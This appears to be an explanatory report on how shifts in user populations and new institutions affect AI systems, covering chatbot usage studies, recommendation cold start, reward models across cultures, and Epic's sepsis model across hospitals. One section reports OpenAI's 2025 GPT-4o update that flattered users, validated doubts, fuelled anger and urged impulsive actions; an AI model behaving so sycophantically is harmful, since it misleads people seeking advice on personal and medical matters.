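The split depends partly on the baseline. Comparing the arrivals with the stayers in June, instead of with everyone in January, attributes 1 word to the stayers' change, 2 to the leavers and 4 to the arrivals, which also add up to 7. Two analysts with the same records could therefore both be correct while reporting different contributions from newcomers.

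The formula also gives every user equal weight. An average over messages can change because some stayers start sending more of them. People who join in February and leave in May do not appear in either of the two months being compared.

### Copilot users kept their habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had the user identifiers needed for this comparison. They followed 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot in English between April and September 2024. Since most people use a chatbot on only a few days, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with at least 50 active days. For the population as a whole, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day.

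Across the whole population of users, simple requests for facts fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. Users' sentences became about one and a half times as long.

To see whether individuals had changed too, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Sentence length rose by only 6 to 10%, and the share of completed tasks by 0 to 2%. The changes in the population were about three times as large. Moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population average rose. The number of different purposes and subjects per person also fell by roughly 10 to 30%.

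The gap between light and heavy users was about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. It already existed in users' early conversations, so practice alone does not explain it.

One weakness of these comparisons is that many individuals had less time to change than the population did. Someone who first used Copilot in August could be followed for two months at most, while the population figures cover six. To avoid this problem, the researchers also took people who were active on only one to four days and grouped them by when they had started. The later starters differed from the earlier ones in the same ways that the population had changed over time. These people had little opportunity to learn in so few days of use, so the most likely explanation is the arrival of different users.

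Another possible explanation is that Microsoft changed the product, so later starters used a different version. Existing users would have had the same changes, and their behaviour changed much less, but settled habits could have made them slower to respond.

Defining a new user as someone absent from January to March creates another difficulty. A person who first appears on 1 April may have been absent for only three months, while one who first appears in September has been absent for at least eight. The earlier groups therefore probably include more occasional users returning after a break, so they could differ from later groups even if first-time users stayed the same. It is also hard to identify users who have left, because the data end in September and someone who seems to have left may only have paused.

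The completion figures deserve less confidence than the others. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each task had been completed. To check its judgements, the two researchers independently labelled 300 conversations from another source, skipping some that were not in English. They agreed with each other on only 62%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample over-represented conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated its agreement with them at 72% and 81%. Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no definite task, such as one where the user wrote only "Hi". A rise in completion may therefore mean that people made more concrete requests, not that the chatbot served them better.

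### A public dataset full of unusual users

Those 300 conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that researchers often use to study chatbot users and to build tests for language models. Users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT models through the website Hugging Face. When Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, changes within individuals were again usually smaller than changes in the population, but the trends often differed from those in Copilot. Information gathering, for instance, became less common in WildChat and more common in Copilot.

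WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations even among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. A language model tested only on WildChat could therefore have users unlike those in its test data from the first day of deployment, even if those users never changed afterwards.

WildChat also makes newcomers hard to count because it identifies people by a scrambled version of their IP address. Someone who moves from home to a café can appear to be two people, and everyone in an office can appear to be one person. Some of the users were probably software. Conversations that began with a repeated template made up 39% of the full collection, and most of the top templates came in sudden bursts after September 2024. The researchers left that later period out of their main analysis.

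### Do people get better at using Claude?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, which might seem to conflict with the Copilot results.

Some of this difference came from what people asked for. Within the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points. When Anthropic also adjusted for model, type of use and country, it was about 4 points. Because all the conversations took place in the same week, improvements to Claude over time cannot explain the gap.

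Long-time users may differ from newcomers because they learned by doing, or because the people who signed up early were different to begin with. Average user tenure was among the longest for tasks such as AI research and startup fundraising, and among the shortest for writing haikus and checking sports scores. Adjusting for the task removes only part of this difference, since two people who request the same financial analysis may not know equally well what to ask for.

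A third explanation is survivorship, because people who get poor results are more likely to leave. Suppose 60 people sign up. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%. Six months later, 20 people from the less successful half have left. If the rest are equally active, their average is (30 × 80% + 10 × 60%) / 40 = 75%. New sign-ups with the original mix still average 70%, so a 5-point gap appears even though nobody has learned anything. The comparison includes only people who were still using Claude in February, so it cannot rule this out.

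Claude itself rated whether each conversation had succeeded. If its ratings have the same weakness as those in the Copilot study, experienced users could score higher partly because they make more concrete requests, which may be a useful skill but is not the same as getting better answers.

The Copilot results make selection more plausible than learning as the main cause, because the study followed the same people over time and found little improvement. They do not settle the question for Claude, because the products and years differ and the Copilot study covers at most six months of use, while Anthropic's longer-tenure group starts at six months. A clearer test would follow everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later quit, and measure success the same way throughout.

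### Changes that need no newcomers

According to the same report, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website and apps between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the overall change to a rise in sign-ups that brought in more casual users, and part of the fall in coursework to students being on holiday in some countries.

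Because these are shares of a total, fewer student conversations would raise the personal share even if nobody else changed. In November, personal use made up 35 of the 81 percentage points that were not coursework. If that proportion had held in February, when 88 points were not coursework, personal use would have been 38%. The decline in coursework alone can therefore explain about 3 of the 7 points, leaving about 4 to be explained by new users or changes in existing ones.

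Usage can swing even more with the calendar. A later report by Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing a Friday with a Saturday could make the same people's weekend habits look like a new population.

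### Newcomers hidden by heavy users

Newcomers seem to have driven the overall trend in Copilot, but on another service they differed in ways the overall trend did not show. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests made between April 2025 and April 2026 by 314,970 users of a platform that runs language models for other people's applications. It measures length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

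Across all requests, typical input length stayed broadly stable at thousands of tokens, while median output length fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Nixon and colleagues then calculated a median for each user and grouped users by when they had joined. Users who joined later tended to send longer inputs and differed more from one another. Their output length changed less and did not show the decline seen across all requests.

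The two sets of figures are compatible because each request counts once in the first and each user counts once in the second. The first therefore mostly reflects the heaviest users, some of which are probably automated applications, so the typical newcomer can be quite different from earlier users without visibly affecting the total. But the figures don't establish that existing users produced the shorter outputs, because a few very active newcomers could have produced them while barely affecting the newcomer medians.

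An operator planning computing capacity needs the figures counted by request, since each request uses the hardware. The figures counted by user are more informative about whether the service suits newcomers.

### How many regular users are new?

Newcomers can change an average only in proportion to their share, π. For chatbots in general, that share may now be fairly small in some countries. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 55.5% had started more than a year earlier, 27.3% six to twelve months earlier, and 15.7% one to six months earlier. Only 1.5% had just begun.

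About 17% of regular users had therefore started within the past six months. If the other 83% kept the same average as before, the newcomers' average would have to differ from it by 29 percentage points to move the overall average by 5. Newcomers affect the average more when a product is young or growing quickly.

The survey probably undercounts newcomers. It recruited people online, where experienced users are easier to reach, and its figures for length of use leave out people who use chatbots less than once a week. It also measured experience with chatbots of any kind. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude is new to Claude but may bring years of chatbot habits.

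### Personal advice and OpenAI's sycophantic update

A company can notice that usage has changed without knowing which users account for the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

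Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that people had begun turning to the chatbot for help with very personal matters, a use that had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for the company. This shift made an existing type of error more harmful, because excessive agreement is a nuisance when someone wants help with an essay but can be dangerous when they are deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

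The passage does not distinguish new users from existing users who had begun to confide in the chatbot. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), suggests that the change came at least partly from existing users. In it, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The sycophancy itself appeared because OpenAI had changed the model, not because of newcomers.

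The UK survey gives a rough upper limit on how much of this use could come from newcomers. Among weekly chatbot users, 31% said they used chatbots for personal and emotional support, and 17% had started within the past six months. Even if all of those newcomers sought such support, the remaining 14 percentage points, nearly half of the total, would have to come from people with more experience. Those people may have sought support from the beginning or started later. Grouping users by sign-up month and counting each group's support conversations over time would show which.

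## How well do models serve individual users they have never seen?

Sign-up records can show how newcomers use a product, but not how well it works for them. A new user may get poor results for two reasons. The model may have too little information about this person, even though it has learned a lot from similar people. For example, a film service with thousands of horror fans cannot recommend horror to a new fan until that person gives some sign of liking it. Or the model may never have learned from similar people, as when an opera lover joins a service whose members have only watched films. The first problem usually shrinks as the person uses the product, but the second lasts until developers train the model on data from similar people.

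A model may make errors on a new user because it has too little information about them or because they are unlike the users it was trained on. Giving the model more information about the user helps to distinguish these causes. If the errors disappear, the model only lacked information. If they remain, the user may be of an unfamiliar kind, or the task may be partly impossible for anyone.

### Predicting strangers' star ratings

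WILDS, released by Koh and colleagues in 2021, offered ten datasets with changes that occur in practice. Many robustness tests at the time used artificial changes, such as adding noise to photographs or recolouring handwritten digits. In one WILDS dataset, a model predicts from the text of an Amazon review how many stars the reviewer gave, from one to five. It trains on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the main test uses 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people. The official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so about nine reviewers in ten get results at least that good.

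The original model, a small language model called DistilBERT, predicted 71.9% of the new reviewers' ratings correctly on average, but only 53.8% at the 10th percentile. Its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile was 18 points for new reviewers and 17 points for people whose other reviews were in the training data, so little of it seems to come from being new. Koh and colleagues had assigned reviewers to the two groups at random, so the difference between the groups is a better estimate of the effect of being new. Accuracy was lower for new reviewers by 2.8 points on average and 3.5 points at the 10th percentile.

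Chance also widens the gap, because each reviewer's accuracy is measured on only 75 reviews. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile of measured accuracy would be about 65%. The rest of the gap comes from lasting differences between reviewers. For example, one reviewer complained that the colour of a pair of shoes faded very quickly but still gave them five stars.

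The Yelp model, which did no worse on new reviewers, was trained on 11,856 people, about nine times as many as the Amazon model. The larger number of people may have helped, though the datasets differ in other ways.

Newer models have improved the Amazon scores only slightly. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a best leaderboard result of 54.7% at the 10th percentile. A newer text model, nomic-embed, reached 55.1%, or 56.4% when it also received 20 other reviews by the same person.

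| Test | Model | Average accuracy (%) | 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, familiar reviewers | DistilBERT | 74.7 | 57.3 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | DistilBERT | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | nomic-embed | 72.2 | 55.1 |
| Amazon, new reviewers, with 20 of their other reviews | nomic-embed | 73.4 | 56.4 |
| Yelp, familiar reviewers | BERT | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| Yelp, new reviewers | BERT | 71.5 | 56.0 |

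These models are all small by current standards, so the table does not show what a large model from 2026 would score.

### How much does a person's history help?

The 20 extra reviews came without star ratings, so the model could learn how a user writes but not directly how generously they rate. This may be why the gain was only about one point.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* also proves a limit on such gains. Information about the user can reduce errors only where it changes the best guess. If knowing the reviewer would change the best guess for 10% of reviews, it can lower the error rate by at most 10 percentage points. The reduction is smaller if the old and new guesses are almost equally likely to be right.

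The potential gain is larger where people disagree more. In another experiment from the same study, a model predicted how positive or negative individual people would find sentences about old age. Five people rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life" anywhere from very positive to very negative. Giving the model each person's age, the region they grew up in and similar details raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. A gain this large may not carry over to people the model has never seen, because a detailed profile could have identified individual raters if some of them also rated training sentences.

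A history can also help for reasons unrelated to the person it describes. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) tests models that receive a user's history along with each request. They were right 78.4% of the time for users seen in training and 73.8% for unseen users. In a small pilot, a model chose film tags for 692 requests from unseen users. It got 346 right with the user's own history, 347 with a similar user's, 343 with a random user's, and 312 with the history hidden. The pilot was a single run, so differences of a few answers mean little, and another user's history helped about as much as the user's own. The histories may mainly have shown the model what a good answer looks like, or a model trained with histories may perform badly without one.

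Accuracy drops much more for new users when the input depends on their bodies. Electromyography records the electrical activity of muscles, for example to recognise hand gestures, and the signals vary with anatomy and electrode placement. In *EMG-FM-Bench*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models on 19 datasets of gestures and leg movements. Average accuracy was 43% on people whose data the models had trained on and 32% on new people. The most accurate model on familiar people fell from 60.1% to 39.0% on new people, below another model that fell from 56.5% to 43.8%.

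Wu and colleagues then gave the models five labelled examples of each movement from the new users. This improved results in 70.2% of model-dataset combinations, but recovered only part of the loss. The examples came from the new users as a group, so the experiment does not show how well a model would do after five examples from each person.

### Cold start in recommendation

Recommendation systems face the lack of information in its purest form, known as the cold-start problem. A common design gives each user u a list of numbers, or vector, pᵤ, and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length. The predicted interest is their dot product:

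score(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for horror and the second for comedy, though in real systems the numbers rarely have such clear meanings. For a user with the vector (0.9, 0.1), a pure horror film, (1, 0), scores 0.9 and a pure comedy, (0, 1), scores 0.1. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the items each user chose tend to score higher than those they did not choose.

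Someone who signs up after training has made no choices, so the system has no vector for them. It can recommend the most popular items, which gives every newcomer the same list and suits those with common tastes. It can also use profile data, for example by averaging the vectors of existing users of the same age and country. Once the person has chosen something, it can build a temporary vector by averaging the vectors of the chosen items. If a horror film has the vector (1, 0) and a comedy has (0, 1), the person's vector would be (1, 0) after the horror film and (0.5, 0.5) after both. Each early choice therefore has a large effect, and a single film chosen for someone else can distort the next recommendations.

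Collecting more of a newcomer's choices solves the problem only if the item vectors capture what the newcomer cares about. Those vectors also come from existing users' choices. If no existing user watches opera, the system has no basis for predicting which productions an opera lover would enjoy, however many that person has already watched.

*AlphaFree* (2026) tests a system that stores no user vectors. The researchers trained it on 80% of users and kept 10% for the final test. For each test user, they revealed a tenth of that person's interactions, or at least one, and had the system predict the rest. Its recall, the share of hidden items that appeared in its top 20 recommendations, was up to 38.65% higher in relative terms than that of the comparison systems. AlphaRec, which relies on user vectors, generalised less well to new users.

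The 38.65% gain is the largest, so typical gains were smaller. Revealing a tenth of each person's interactions also gives the model unequal amounts of information, with one interaction from someone who has ten and 20 from someone who has 200. The results do not show how quickly recommendations improve with each choice. The researchers split users at random, so the new users resembled the old ones. The test therefore measures how well the model handles missing information, but not how well it serves unfamiliar kinds of user.

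*MoF* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. An earlier method, HYDRA, keeps a separate component of about 2.26 megabytes for each user and must train a new one for each newcomer. MoF instead learns components that all users share. On every measure in the comparison, it did better for new users without extra training than HYDRA did with extra training. *MoF* also reports that the method generalised well when trained on 100 users and tested on 1,000 others. So a newcomer does not always need individual training, though beating HYDRA does not prove that MoF served new users as well as those it was trained on.

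### One score for everyone

Developers of chatbots often teach a language model what people like by means of a reward model, which gives each possible reply a score. To build one, they show raters two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Let x be the request, y₊ the reply the rater chose and y₋ the other one. The reward model assigns each a score r and turns the difference into a probability, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

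P(rater prefers y₊) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a reply's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

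The scoring formula has no term for the individual user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), 60% of raters prefer direct replies and 40% prefer careful qualifications. The best-fitting scores put direct replies ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The gap would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards directness or the raters formed two firmly opposed camps. A language model trained to maximise the score will tend to write direct replies for everyone. If only 20% of the people who join later want directness, that style will not suit most of them.

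Gârbacea argues, without measuring the effect, that this is a serious problem because a few thousand raters stand in for billions of users. Users can partly avoid the problem by stating their preferences in the request, which the reward model does receive.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models use such statements. The benchmark has 1,097 tasks, each with four replies that differ in style, for example in how formal, technical or concise they are. For each reply, a language model wrote a version of the request that only this reply suits. When the task is to define armed robbery, for instance, one request asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases.

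The best of 24 reward models scored the suitable reply higher than an unsuitable one in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The highest score for ranking the suitable reply above all three others was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. The request already implied the right style, so lack of information cannot explain these errors. The reward models responded to such cues, but not reliably. However, language models wrote all the requests and replies, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so the scores do not measure how often real newcomers would be dissatisfied.

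### Raters from other countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues used real people's choices. Their main data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations, many on controversial subjects, in which people from different countries rated chatbot replies. They held out 15% of the people in each of seven countries and tested how often a general reward model, OpenAssistant, predicted which of two replies these people preferred. For each country, they then trained the model further on the other people's ratings and tested it again.

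| Country | General reward model (%) | After training on that country's raters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 |

For Mexican raters, the general model's accuracy was little better than chance. Training on other Mexican raters raised it by nine points, even though the training data included nothing from the people in the test. This suggests that the general model had lacked information about Mexican users as a group. But some of the gain may come from exposure to PRISM's conversations, which training on another country's raters would also provide. Training on raters from the same country barely raised accuracy for Australians and lowered it by two points for South Africans.

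Oh and colleagues also tried training only on choices the general model had predicted wrongly, to focus on what was distinctive about each country. Average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. People in these countries evidently share many preferences with the general model's raters, so a model that learns only the differences predicts their choices poorly. A method that combined milder filtering with less weight on extreme disagreements reached 63.4%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on each country's data.

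Reward models do not always do best for English speakers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of four, for ten cultures. The model with the highest average scored 71.5% for English, its second-lowest result, compared with 83.4% for German and 69.9% for Arabic. Another model in the top ten did best on English, at 77.5%, and worst on Vietnamese, at 64.3%. The questions and replies differed between cultures, so a low score may mean that the replies were harder to tell apart rather than that the model served that culture poorly.

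Choosing a reply with a general reward model can be worse than choosing one at random. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had language models write 8 or 16 replies to each question about social situations in different cultures, then used reward models to pick the best. On one benchmark, CultureForest, random choice scored 56.9, and all seven general reward models scored lower, between 54.5 and 56.7. Two reward models trained on cultural norms scored between 58.7 and 60.2, although the largest general model had more than 17 times as many parameters as either. On the researchers' own benchmark, however, the general reward models matched or beat random choice.

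Using a general reward model for training instead of selection did far more damage. When Yuan and colleagues trained one language model this way, its score on CultureForest fell from 56.2 to 24.0, but its score on their own benchmark rose from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5. Both scores rose when they used the reward model trained on cultural norms. A general reward model may therefore improve the answers to some cultural questions while making others much worse.

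### Language models trained on other people's requests

Seegmiller and Preum compared replies from language models trained on different groups of users. They divided WildChat users into eight groups by when they first appeared and how many requests they sent per day, and separately into nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. They trained models on each group's conversations, then gave the same requests from one group to a model trained on that group and a model trained on another. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

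Models trained on a different user group lost 85 to 89% of these comparisons and won about 2%, with the rest tied. Models trained on a different region lost 88% and won 1%. The comparisons used each group's data on both sides, so differences in the quality of the groups' training data alone cannot explain the result. The loss rates don't measure how much worse the replies were, because a model whose replies were always slightly worse would lose every time.

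Differences between the requests also don't easily explain the size of the effect. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same mix, user groups scored 0.61 and regions only about 0.05, yet the loss rates were nearly identical. Another possible reason is that the winning models had trained on the same people who supplied the test requests. Heavy users often reuse a template, so a model trained on their group could have seen near copies of the test requests. In that case, part of its advantage would come from familiarity with particular people, and a new user from the same group would benefit less.

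Region is also an imprecise guide to a user's background. Seegmiller and Preum kept only English requests, but one of their examples from Paris is in French, so some of the regional difference may come from language. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and were trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 requests from each region or user group. A large chatbot trained on a much wider range of users may lose far less performance with new users.

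## What happens when a new institution adopts a model?

When a hospital adopts a prediction model, all its patients are new to the model at once, as are its laboratory, record system and habits of care. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "setting drift" for poor performance that results from such differences between institutions. Hospitals provide the best evidence on moving a model to a new institution because they record what later happens to their patients, and independent researchers have published the results.

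### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company developed it on pooled data from three healthcare organisations. The data covered 405,000 patient encounters (hospital visits or stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

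*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies of this version, covering 922,754 encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70. The eleven individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the lowest figure Epic had reported. The evidence is narrow despite the many encounters, because two of the results come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping periods, and the other nine come from hospitals in a single network.

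The low AUROC meant many false alarms for staff. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model triggered an alert for nearly one in five patients there, only 12% of whom had sepsis. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Not all of Epic's models did so much worse at new hospitals. For the deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. The AUROC varied between studies, though, from 0.63 in a group of 500 Covid-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital in the Yale New Haven system. The index that predicts death within the coming months or year had an AUROC of 0.76 in outside studies, compared with 0.89 in Epic's.

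### Different ways of counting sepsis

Some of the gap for the sepsis model comes from how researchers measured performance, according to the University of Michigan. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

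Kamran and colleagues showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and used each patient's highest score, but changed which scores counted:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases above the alert threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79 |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38 |
| Only scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20 |

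In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Such an alert is correct but gives the doctor little new information. Part of the drop may also occur because patients have had fewer tests early in a stay, which leaves the model with less data.

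Michigan was not among the three organisations that supplied Epic's training data, yet the model's AUROC there could be above Epic's reported range or far below it, depending on which scores the researchers counted. The difference between Epic's figures and the pooled 0.65 is therefore a poor measure of how much performance the model lost at new hospitals. Measuring that loss would require applying the same definition and timing at the original and new hospitals.

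Patel and colleagues suggest other reasons, including a model fitted too closely to its development data, different patients and the passage of time. They also mention that hospitals use different alert thresholds, but these do not affect the AUROC.

The measured performance of Epic's second version still depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group that had trained this version on its own patients. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition common in research, and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The patients and the model were the same each time, so only the change in definition can explain these differences.

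### Why sicker patients are harder to rank

Differences in measurement are much less likely to explain the variation among the nine networked hospitals, because one research team studied them all. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. Figures in the review by Patel and colleagues show the same tendency. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. But the relationship is loose, since one hospital with 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60 and another with 8.2% had 0.70.

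The AUROC is probably lower at these hospitals because their patients without sepsis are also very ill. A patient having cancer treatment, for instance, may have a fast pulse and an abnormal white blood cell count without having sepsis, and is harder to tell apart from a septic patient than someone with a sprained ankle is. A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUROC by itself, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect how well the model ranks septic patients above others.

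### Version 2 in four health systems

The second version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, in four US health systems. Each system had fine-tuned the model before using it, and the researchers applied the Sepsis-3 definition at all four.

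Each system had its own threshold, set so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

| Measure | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
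| Encounters with sepsis (%) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

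The original model ran silently alongside version 2, which did better at every site and every threshold. The original had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 0.07 and 0.14. Version 2 also depended less on what doctors had already noticed. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers measured performance against the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

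Performance still depended heavily on the hospital. The original model's AUROC at its best site was 0.84, higher than the new model's 0.82 at Michigan. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced some of them.

The thresholds did not transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If Emory had used 14, its staff would have received more alerts. Fine-tuning may contribute to this because it gives each site a slightly different model, so a score of 30 doesn't necessarily mean the same risk everywhere.

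### Why did the AUROC still differ?

Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital that treats complex cases. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a hospital that serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Half of encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so they must have included many brief emergency visits. Patients who go home soon are usually easy for a model to rank below patients with sepsis.

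At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that tested the model only on these admitted patients would therefore report a much lower AUROC than one that included all encounters, even for the same model. This probably explains some of the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth.

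Sepsis also began in the emergency department more often at Emory (71.5% of cases) than at Michigan (38.9%). Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be harder to predict, because the patient is already being treated for something else.

Another difference came from the hospitals' routines. In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable without a completed blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could reduce this loss by testing blood sooner, without changing the model.

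### How much did fine-tuning contribute?

Version 2 has both a new design and local fine-tuning, so comparing it with version 1 doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without fine-tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86, well within the range of the four systems that had fine-tuned the model. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. So the new design may account for much of the improvement.

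The results were much worse when Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, with an average AUROC of only 0.62 for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model reached 0.84 over the same horizon. The gap may reflect different evaluation methods as well as any benefit of fine-tuning for hourly warnings. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they never compared a newly arrived patient with someone on the third day. Time since arrival is a strong predictor, since 72% of their sepsis cases began within 12 hours, but their method gives the model no credit for using it. A direct test would run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

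Small hospitals may have too little data to fine-tune the model. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study, both critical access hospitals, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to reach 35,000 on its own. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by pooling about 250,000 encounters across its hospitals, though a model trained this way mostly reflects the larger ones.

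### The same alert at different hospitals

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same everywhere, its alerts would be right more often at hospitals with more sepsis. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

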